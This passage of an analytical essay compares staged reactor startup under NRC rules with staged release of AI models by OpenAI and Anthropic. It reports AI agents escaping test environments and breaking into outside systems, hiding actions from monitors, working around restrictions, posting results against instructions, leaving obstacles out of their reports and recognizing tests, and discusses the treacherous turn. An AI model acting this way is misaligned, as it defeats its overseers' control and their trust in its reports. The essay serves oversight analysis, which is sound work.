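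Outsiders can't easily tell what DOE required at that hold point. The Vanguard USA's *DOE Clears Oklo’s Groves-1 Test Reactor for Operations* (2026) found no announcement of the decision on DOE's website, and no date for it. Oklo (2026) announced the decision in a press release that gives no test results and says only that first criticality was "at low power". Oklo may now run the reactor without further DOE hold points, but the work it lists, such as training staff, testing the control rod drives and checking its physics models, needs little heat. The clearance therefore isn't evidence that Groves-1 has reached its design output of 15 megawatts of heat.

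Valar may have gone further than zero-power criticality, the announced result for Antares, Deployable Energy and Aalo. According to UNIAN's *В США хочуть створити дата-центр з 456 ядерними реакторами*, a Ukrainian report that cites another outlet, the company ran an Nvidia computer on electricity from Ward 250 on July 1. If so, the reactor was producing useful heat within a month of its first criticality. But powering one computer would take only a tiny fraction of the heat that a commercial unit has to handle.

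### What Part 53 asks about testing

The companies can apply to the NRC for their commercial plants under Part 53, which has been in force since April 2026, or they can still use Part 50 or Part 52.

Part 53 requires a developer to demonstrate that each safety feature can do its job, through a combination of analysis, test programs, prototype testing and operating experience. The demonstration must account for how the features affect one another and the full range of conditions in which they must work. This requirement sets no power levels for tests, so the developer has to propose and defend its own plateaus, and the levels in Regulatory Guide 1.68 may not suit its design. For example, a helium-cooled core can't suffer the boiling crisis that limits a water-cooled one, so its crew would project fuel temperature at each plateau instead of the margin to that crisis (DNBR).

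Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, notes that Part 53 also gives a larger role to probabilistic risk assessment, a calculation of how likely each chain of failures is and what it would cause. Its results now determine, among other things, which equipment counts as safety equipment. Analysts can take a familiar pump's failure rate from decades of records, but they have few data for a new one, and a startup program can't supply many. If a valve works in all 30 tests, analysts can say with 95 percent confidence only that it fails less than about one time in ten. To show that it fails less than one time in a thousand, the crew would need about 3,000 tests without a failure. Estimates for a first plant therefore rest largely on judgment, which is a good reason to add backup equipment or to raise power slowly.

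### Reusing a demonstration

10 CFR 50.43(e), the existing rule for new designs, requires a company either to show through analysis, tests and experience that its safety features work, or to test a prototype plant. The rule the NRC finalized in October 2026 adds a paragraph (f), which lets the company cite a previous DOE or military authorization as part of that proof. It also makes a matching change to Part 53, and the agency has proposed a similar provision for very small reactors.

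In return, the company must identify how the earlier authorization satisfies each NRC requirement for which the company cites it. It must also address any changes in the plant's design, function, hazards, site or safety-case assumptions, and show that the changed plant meets the NRC's requirements.

Suppose a company has run a sodium-cooled test reactor at a few watts and wants to build the same core to run at 30 megawatts. It could cite the test reactor's fuel loading at criticality and the strength of its control rods, as well as DOE's review of its fuel handling if the equipment is the same. For heat removal, it could cite only DOE's review of its calculations, so it would need other evidence, such as tests with electric heaters or a slow power ascension at the new plant.

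The rule leaves some room for argument on this point. The presidential order behind it covers designs that DOE or the military have tested and that "have demonstrated the ability to function safely". It calls for the NRC to review only new risks, not those that the earlier review addressed. A company could argue that DOE's safety analysis had addressed overheating, even though no test had. The NRC could answer that the duty to address changes in function covers a rise from watts to megawatts. The NRC's reading seems to me to fit the wording better, but the first applications will show how its staff apply the rule. In November the agency issued voluntary guidance on how to apply, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026).

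### Speed, independence and the July 4 deadline

ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* reports that the rule drew 136 separate comments. Supporters, including the Heritage Foundation and two companies in the pilot program, Valar and Deep Fission, called the traditional route slow and expensive. Their argument has merit. The HTR-PM took about eleven years to build, while Oklo went from bare ground to criticality in less than a year, though with a far smaller and simpler reactor. An early test can also expose a wrong physics model before a company has spent years and hundreds of millions of dollars on a plant designed around it.

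Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists and state energy agencies from Oregon and New York, worried that the NRC would in effect accept another department's judgment, that some of the data might be classified, and that DOE and military projects follow different standards for risk and containment. DOE also has a stake in the results. It chose the companies, approved their reactors and worked to the president's deadline, and it announced Valar's criticality under a headline that began "Department of Energy Celebrates". Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s largely because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

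The NRC replied that "nothing in this rule allows the NRC to forego an independent review", and it added a subsection to confirm that its safety standards had not changed. How thorough that review is depends on the people doing it. NRC staff spent ten weeks on Vogtle's request to rely on tests at another AP1000, and a zero-power test reactor differs from a commercial plant much more than two AP1000s differ from each other. The agency is losing staff, and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more positions. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that those leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks", FedScoop reported. In November the NRC narrowed the role of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which had warned about the poorly validated dryer calculations before Vermont Yankee's uprate.

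A fixed deadline also puts pressure on the people at a hold point to approve results before they are good enough. There is no public evidence that any of the five crews skipped a test to meet the deadline or that DOE overlooked a bad result. But the order called for criticality, which a reactor can reach without its cooling system removing any heat, so the companies could meet it and leave the most difficult tests for later. Hurrying this step was fairly safe, but it would be much riskier to hurry the rise to full power.

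Valar has proposed 456 reactors on federal land in Utah, with the first running in 2028, according to TechRadar's *Nearly 10,000 acres of Utah public land could host 456 nuclear reactors*. The HTR-PM, which uses the same coolant as Valar's Ward 250 and a similar fuel, took 27 months to go from first criticality to commercial operation. If Ward 250 took as long, it would finish in September 2028, and a design fault that appeared only then could already be in the first commercial units.

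## How AI developers have released new systems in stages

A reactor crew raises one quantity, power, while an AI developer can raise several. It can let more people use the system, connect it to more tools (such as a web browser or a company's files), let it work longer without a person checking, or use it more widely among its own staff. Staged release means raising some of these in steps. The order varies, and a company's own staff often use a system heavily long before the public sees it.

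### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce false news, spam and impersonations. GPT-2 is a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. In February OpenAI published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It published a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

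Between releases of GPT-2, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse and worked with outside researchers on how convincing people found the model's text and how well software could detect it. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, so it published the full model. But it had never set a level of misuse that would make it stop, and a model can't be withdrawn once thousands of people have downloaded it. The staged release gave researchers time to study the model, though critics doubted the motive. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, a later newsletter article, says that moves like withholding GPT-2 often looked as much like publicity stunts as safety measures.

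### Thresholds for what a model can do

A model's size is a poor guide to its dangers. In 2023, developers began to tie safeguards to what a model could do in tests. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September and calls it the first of its kind. The company graded models by how dangerous their abilities were, listed the safeguards each grade required, and pledged to pause if it didn't have them in time.

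OpenAI published its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. In that first version, OpenAI promised a Safety Advisory Group and a scorecard of the current risk in each category it tracked. It also planned to test for dangerous abilities at least every time the effective computing power behind a model doubled. A model with 32 times the effective computing power of the last one tested would therefore go through at least five rounds of tests on the way, much like a reactor's power plateaus. According to OpenAI (2025), the advisory group draws its members from across the company, evaluates risk levels, thresholds and safeguards, and advises the company's leaders, who make the decisions.

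METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared three such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All three set conditions for halting development and release if safeguards were insufficient, and all included tests during training, before release and after release. The companies also reserved the right to update their policies as they learned more.

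Anthropic used that right in February 2026, when it rewrote its policy and dropped the pledge to pause. It no longer promises to stop for lack of safeguards if it doesn't have a significant lead over its competitors. The case for the change is that a pause by one careful company does little good if a careless one overtakes it. But a limit that depends on competitors' progress can stop applying even when the model's test results are as bad as before.

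Anthropic now relies more on risk reports, in which it publishes its own assessment of the danger and invites outside review. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report about AI systems automating research, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version to reflect its review. Such a review can influence the company's argument, but it gives the reviewer no say over whether the company continues training.

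### A model for selected customers

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to selected organizations. It wanted defenders to find and repair their own weaknesses before attackers had similar tools. The company made this decision itself, and it had not previously limited the number of users on this scale because of a measured ability.

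Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, soon argued that such decisions shouldn't be left to companies. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared the speed of AI with the slowness of political institutions. The Decoder reported that he cited the experience with Mythos Preview as evidence that laws requiring companies to be open about their models were no longer enough. He wanted compulsory tests by qualified outsiders in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, a government agency could block or withdraw a model, as aviation regulators can with an aircraft.

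### Agents that left their test environments

The most serious incidents of 2026 happened before any public release and involved agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a computer's command line. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic also found Claude models had reached the open internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed, and had got into outside organizations' systems.

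Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a careful public release would have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. It points out that the AI agents responsible attacked much earlier in development, whereas outsiders until recently saw mainly the final version of a model, shortly before release. It adds that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model.

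OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the July incident and held back its larger runs of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, for longer. Anthropic halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

### GPT-6 Astra from pause to release

OpenAI was meanwhile preparing GPT-6 Astra, which had no part in the Hugging Face attack. The company's framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

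| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out the Critical level, and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security rules |
| August 28 | Restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra |
| September 1 | Rated Astra as Critical |
| September 3 | Released GPT-6 Astra |
| September 29 | Added "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra |

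OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes new rules covering isolated test environments, limits on network access, and stronger protection for the model's parameters. Automated monitors checked the model's written reasoning during training, testing and other work, and triggered a security response if something looked dangerous. OpenAI took these steps without waiting for proof that Astra had crossed the threshold, because it couldn't rule that out.

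OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests that followed. Astra scored 100 percent on a benchmark of known software flaws, but those flaws might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public between June and August in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it took over a computer through a well-protected browser and gained full control of a protected operating system. Whether that amounts to "many" systems is a matter of judgment, and OpenAI chose the more cautious answer.

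The threshold existed before the tests, but OpenAI announced no figure for how good the safeguards had to be. It concluded that they would "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". One piece of evidence was that Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement. It still means that an attacker with ten independent tries of the same quality would get through at least once with a probability of

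1 − 0.915¹⁰ = 0.59

Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other layers of protection, including software that scans conversations and stricter rules for suspicious accounts. Those layers could stop many of the attempts that get past the model, so the 59 percent figure is an illustration and a poor guide to the actual risk.

OpenAI also set traps modelled on the Hugging Face attack, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems when it couldn't solve its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. The company didn't give the number of tests. As with the new valve in the earlier example, a few dozen clean results can't rule out an occasional failure. A model that recognizes a test may also behave better in it.

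At release, ordinary customers got a model with strict limits on hacking help, and only a small group of testers got its advanced cybersecurity abilities. More defenders were to follow through a program called Daybreak Blue. Less than four weeks later, the always-on agents also raised Astra's autonomy. OpenAI (2026) recorded that step as an appendix to the system card, the safety document it publishes with a model.

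### A second pause, and a model that stayed inside

In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, then resumed both 11 days later, on October 1. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement about the pause at length.

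During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses before it resumed, and reported that it "did not find a route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit" while evading its monitors. This is useful evidence about the monitors, but the standard is loose because it doesn't rule out a route that takes effort. Before the exercise, OpenAI had promised only that it would resume when it was confident in its safeguards.

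Independent reviewers checked part of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported on October 23 that METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI had also told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

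On September 28, during the pause, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do. If the report is right, this is the clearest case of a test result keeping a finished model from the public. OpenAI published no passing mark, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short.

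Releases resumed in November. The first was GPT-6 Cyber, built for security work and trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. It went to a small number of approved customers, as reported by Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*. Within two weeks, OpenAI had also released GPT-6.2 Astra to paying users. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) lists what the company found:

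- It took control of the target in 53.5 percent of attempts on recent flaws in V8 and Chrome, against 31.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra.
- In tests by the security firm Irregular, it failed to break into any fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges went unsolved.
- It was OpenAI's first public model at the High level for self-improvement, the ability to help build better AI systems.
- It left the obstacles it had met out of its reports more often than before, and showed more signs of recognizing tests.
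- In early tests, it resisted attempts to get around its rules less well than GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI held off on letting more of its own staff use the model in Codex, its programming tool, until it had checked the model's behavior, improved the isolation of its research environments, and built a central system called Control Room that can stop a model's tasks. The July incident had shown that this stage, wider internal use, was dangerous. The company responded to the weaker resistance by adjusting the model's limits on refusals. When it released the model, it was still investigating why the model left things out of its reports.

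### Arguing that a training run is safe

Someone has to argue from test results that the next step is safe. In safety-critical industries, engineers write this argument out as a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In September 2026, OpenAI published a paper on safety cases for training, which extends the idea to the period before there is a system to deploy.

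A safety case breaks one broad claim into smaller ones that evidence can support or refute. The four claims that Apollo Research is now checking at OpenAI, in a project described below, show how this works:

1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' controls.
2. Strong tests do not provoke it to do so.
3. It has not tried to do so during internal use.
4. Monitors would detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

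The third claim depends on the fourth. Suppose a model has tried five times to get around its controls. If the monitors have an 80 percent chance of catching each attempt, they would miss all five about once in 3,000 cases (0.2⁵), so a clean record is strong evidence against five such attempts. If the chance is only 10 percent, they would miss all five 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵), and a clean record is almost no evidence. A reviewer therefore has to test the monitors before giving any weight to the absence of alarms.

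### The steps compared

In each of these cases, the company that built the model also decided whether to go on.

| Case | What the step increased | What the company measured | Criterion fixed beforehand | Who decided | Could an outsider stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Size of the published model | Misuse, and how convincing the text was | None | OpenAI | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | Users, limited to selected organizations | Ability to find and exploit flaws | No public one for limiting access | Anthropic | Not beforehand |
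| GPT-6 Astra, August | Internal use and training, partly paused | Hacking ability | Critical threshold | OpenAI | Not beforehand |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Users, then permitted hacking work, then autonomy | Hacking ability, refusals, staying within limits | The threshold, but no figure for the safeguards | OpenAI | Not beforehand |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Users (shelved) | Staying within limits | No public figure | OpenAI | Not beforehand |
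| Training restart, October 1 | Training and internal use | Whether agents could escape unseen | No public figure | OpenAI | Not beforehand |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | Internal use, then users | Hacking, self-improvement, honesty of reports | High and Critical thresholds | OpenAI | Not beforehand |

No American regulator had to approve any of these steps. In the European Union, the Commission can ask a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, but only once the model is on the market. The governance framework that OpenAI wrote in May 2026 to meet European and Californian law covers internal use in only some cases.

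State attorneys general have more influence over OpenAI than over its competitors because they negotiated terms when the company restructured. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) argues that those terms give the company's nonprofit parent control over the kind of decision OpenAI made after the summer, such as how quickly to resume training. The group also sees early signs that the nonprofit is not exercising the required oversight. In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit can change what a company does next, but it comes long after the decision it concerns.

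### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Amodei promised in September to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Later that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord, agreeing to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic moved first, announcing on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that the outside evaluator METR had begun work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may publicly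 object to. Other evaluators get less access, and those at the lowest of three levels need approval to publish.

OpenAI's program, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on November 16, gives four organizations separate tasks.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, six people for four months | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Free to talk only to staff whom OpenAI has approved |
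| METR | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and its monitors | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce, six weeks | OpenAI's own tests of model behavior | Only approved models, documents and researchers |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain the limits of Apollo's work as essential, and OpenAI agreed to it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but it may not ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

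Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the program because nobody had forced OpenAI to start it, but concluded it fell short of Altman's promise. That seems right, since ordinary employees don't need permission to talk to most colleagues.

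Employees matter here because they know where to look for problems. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI had fired three people in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

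Another difficulty is that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Both developers also choose their own evaluators.

The main power these evaluators have is to publish their findings. In early November, METR reported on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up the development of its own models. Some people in the field responded by calling for new regulation, but Anthropic remained free to continue at the same speed.

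## Whether the reactor method carries over to AI

AI companies already release some systems in stages, and a few now let outsiders observe. Unlike reactor owners, they set few written limits in advance and don't need outside approval to move to the next stage. Companies or governments could add both written limits and outside approval. Whether these would work for AI as they do for a new reactor depends on how similar the two technologies are. Some authors doubt that staged release can make AI safe at all. Others support the idea but think AI companies have adopted the language of nuclear safety without following its practices.

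### Learning by release

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains why the company releases its systems in stages, an approach it calls iterative deployment. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any mental work a person can, to arrive in a single jump. If that were true, developers could only rehearse for the jump and treat each earlier system with great caution, which is how OpenAI explains its handling of GPT-2. The company now sees AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, people learn how to make the next system safe mainly by using the current one, and gradual release also gives society time to adapt.

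OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the best example of the reactor method in AI, which involved a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it, and OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed this behavior. OpenAI noticed the problem because it was monitoring a limited group of staff who were using the model, and it paused their access. It then wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole task instead of judging each action alone. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the old cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

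A reactor crew does much the same when it finds a fault at a low power plateau. No one had anticipated the AI model's fault before people used it. But OpenAI alone judged how serious the remaining failures were, and the replay was small. OpenAI also published the account in the same month that its agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test, which was not part of this limited release.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected that the company's reasoning favored releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). A reactor program has the opposite default. Operators hold power steady until the results justify raising it, so a missing result stops the increase just as a bad one does. It is unclear from OpenAI's post which default applies. With Astra in August 2026, the company followed the reactor rule, applying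 stricter controls because it couldn't rule out the Critical level.

### Borrowing from nuclear safety

OpenAI says that its layered defences draw on aerospace, nuclear power and self-driving cars. Some want to borrow more from other industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Marie Buhl and colleagues, argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. In *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, the think tank CFG looks for lessons in nuclear, aviation, food and drug safety. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes Akash Wasil's proposal for "affirmative safety", under which developers would have to show that their work keeps certain risks below limits set in advance.

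*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) goes further and describes a system in which companies would first have to notify the government of large training runs. Later they might have to submit a risk assessment, possibly a safety case like those nuclear plants need, and eventually wait for a regulator's approval.

Critics of the comparison say that AI lacks nuclear technology's centralized control, clear physical limits and distinct catastrophic events. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) replies that the critics have weapons in mind, while the right comparison is with power stations. That reply is weak because power stations also have centralized control and clear physical limits, with an operator, a fence and a known maximum output.

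The safety engineers Feakins and colleagues support borrowing the safety case, but they think AI researchers have taken only the last part of the method. British nuclear engineers formally introduced the safety case in 1965, and in established use it covers a system from early design to retirement. Most AI versions rely on release tests that found nothing wrong to show that a finished model is safe. Feakins and colleagues argue that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions made throughout their design, not because test aircraft didn't crash. Their criticism also applies to copying power plateaus. By the time a reactor reaches 25 percent power, engineers have already used its design to predict what should happen at 50 percent, and the startup program checks that prediction. An AI developer that copied only the plateaus, without the design argument, would have much less to check.

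*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025), from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, is harsher. It follows Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped found risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy technologists only measure a risk, and society decides how much of it to accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk of ordinary life. A safety case then shows that a system meets such a limit in a particular use. Khlaaf and Myers West say that Google DeepMind has this backwards, because its framework takes its safety targets from a safety case. They also reject testing a general-purpose model for safety in the abstract, just as aviation authorities don't certify a "generic" vehicle.

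A staged release can answer part of this, because each stage can define a use, such as writing code for company staff without an internet connection. It doesn't settle who sets the limit. The paper also treated the idea that AI models could cause harm independently as speculation, which is hard to maintain after the break-ins of 2026, but its point about limits doesn't depend on that view.

### Why a good record at low steps might mean little

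In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described what he called the treacherous turn. While an AI system is weak, bad behavior would get it corrected or shut down, so a system whose aims conflict with its makers' has a reason to behave well until it is strong enough to get its way. Both a safe system and a dangerous one would then pass the early tests. If an engineer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a system is dangerous, and both kinds are certain to pass, the chance is still 10 percent after a thousand passes. In that case, staged release would increase the system's power without reducing uncertainty about whether it is dangerous.

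Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reached a similar conclusion in a 2022 essay without assuming deceit. He expects that a system's abilities will at some point extend quickly to many new kinds of problem, but that the training that kept its behavior acceptable will not. Earlier test results would then describe what was in effect a different system. The steam tone at Quad Cities was a similar physical case, since it was absent at every power level where engineers had measured.

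One reply is that a system would probably conceal things badly before it could conceal them perfectly, so attempts should show up before the dangerous ones succeed. The incidents of 2026 fit this pattern. But catching an attempt helps only if the developer treats it as a fault with an unknown cause. If the developer instead trains the model until the attempts disappear, it may have removed the aim behind them or taught the model to hide it, and the test results would look the same.

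### Predictions written before the test

Reactor engineers predict each test result beforehand and treat a large difference from the prediction as a sign that they have misunderstood the plant, even when the result is safe. AI developers have published thresholds for how much of an ability would be too much, but they seldom publish forecasts of what their tests will find.

AI developers could apply the reactor method to some quantities. OpenAI researchers showed in 2020 that a language model's average error in predicting the next word falls smoothly as developers add parameters, data and computing power. Developers can therefore estimate that error before a large training run. Nobody has a comparable formula for how often a model will try to leave its test environment.

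A company can still base a forecast on experience. Suppose its monitor has flagged 4 sessions in every 10,000, and it is about to run 100,000 more. It should expect about 40 flags, and if nothing has changed, there is a 95% chance that the count will fall between about 28 and 52. If 90 flags arrive, the model or its users have changed. If only 5 arrive, the monitor may have stopped working, just as a silent neutron detector may be broken, and a company that had set only an upper limit would mistake the low count for an improvement.

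### What 10,000 quiet sessions show

Suppose that a serious failure has the same probability p in every session, and that sessions are independent. The chance of n sessions without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that still gives a clean run at least 5 percent of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 trouble-free sessions, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. If the company then moves to 100,000 sessions, it could still see about 30 serious failures.

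Thirty failures is the pessimistic end of the range, and the true rate may be zero. A rate of 0.7 failures per 10,000 sessions would have given an even chance of the clean record, and it would produce about 7 failures at the next step. The bound depends only on how much larger the next step is. With k times as many sessions as the clean record, it is about 3k failures, or 6 for a doubling and 30 for a tenfold step. The company would need 300,000 clean sessions to be 95 percent sure that the rate is below one failure in 100,000. Counting clean sessions can therefore never justify a larger step if even one failure is unacceptable.

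The reactor crew in the earlier example had an easier task because a formula connects heat output to power. One good measurement at 50 percent power was enough to project the fuel's margin to the next trip set point. No such formula exists for AI sessions, and a clean record doesn't show why the sessions were clean. Physical models can also be incomplete. The buffeting formula left out the tone at Quad Cities, but engineers could find the cause afterwards and advise later plants on the shape of their pipes.

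The rule of three also assumes that the next sessions resemble the earlier ones. In a staged release they don't, because early users are mostly staff and chosen partners. If one public session in 20,000 comes from a skilled attacker, a release of 100,000 sessions will contain about five such sessions, while the 10,000 staff sessions contained none. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong discussion, likewise argues that no small test team, however skilled, will draw out of a model everything that the whole internet will. It recommends setting thresholds lower to allow for this.

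The same arithmetic gives the amount of testing a safeguard needs. Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce the Safety Integrity Level scale, which engineers use for protective functions such as an automatic shutdown. The last column below applies the rule of three to the upper end of each range.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Tests without a failure needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 10 percent | 30 |
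| 2 | 0.1 to 1 percent | 300 |
| 3 | 0.01 to 0.1 percent | 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.001 to 0.01 percent | 30,000 |

Astra's refusals failed in 8.5 percent of OpenAI's attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, so on their own they would rank at level 1. The comparison is harsh, because the tests used only deliberate tricks. OpenAI also has other layers of protection. If software that scans conversations stopped 95 percent of what got past the model, and the two failed independently, the combined failure rate would be about 0.4 percent, which is level 2. But attackers look for requests that get past every layer at once, so independence is the assumption most likely to be false.

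### Harm at the first step

A core that has run only at 5 percent power holds about a twentieth of the dangerous fission products it would hold at full power. Some AI harms also shrink with the size of the release. If a system gives dangerous medical advice once in 50,000 conversations, a release to 1 percent of its eventual users will cause about 1 percent of the injuries that a full release would.

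Other harms don't depend on the number of users. The first copy of a trained model has the same abilities as the millionth. One attacker using a model as good at hacking as Astra could do serious damage, and so could the model itself if it were connected to the right systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as their abilities grow.

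In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix and colleagues study how AI companies use their new models internally. They note that even a test reactor needs a safety analysis and a security plan on file with the NRC before anyone builds or runs it. But they left reactors out of their main comparison because the danger from a test reactor is usually more local than the danger from a toxic chemical that gets into air or water. An AI agent with internet access is more like the chemical, since the harm it causes can also spread.

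A developer can limit the opportunity for harm at the start by withholding internet access, passwords and long unsupervised tasks, and can grant them later. Permissions are therefore a better counterpart to reactor power than the number of users. By that measure, some companies have taken the steps in the wrong order. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI ran tests and came to believe that the production safeguards it had at the time would have prevented the incident. If that is right, the models its customers used were under stronger safeguards than the agents in its own test environment.

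### Steps that nobody can undo

A reactor trip stops the chain reaction within seconds. A company that runs a model on its own computers can stop it almost as fast, and OpenAI's monitors already stop some of Astra's tasks automatically. In ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex, the user may then get a chance to review the action and continue, but when software calls the model directly, the task ends.

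A developer can't shut down every copy of a model if someone steals its weights, the parameters that make it work, or if the developer publishes them, because anyone with suitable computers can then run it. The results of a model's work can also spread beyond the developer's control. In OpenAI's account, the long-running model once posted a research result on a public site, although its user had told it to report only inside the company. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own record attempts. That did no damage because the method was only a faster way to train a small language model, but a working attack on a common browser could spread just as easily.

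Decay heat is a partial counterpart to a stolen model, because it also continues after the reactor shuts down. But a stolen model doesn't fade by a known formula as decay heat does. A careful plan would therefore require protection against theft before the first step, just as crews close the containment before the first chain reaction. It would leave publishing the weights until last, with separate criteria, because publication can't be undone if a later test finds a problem.

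### A system that may recognize the test

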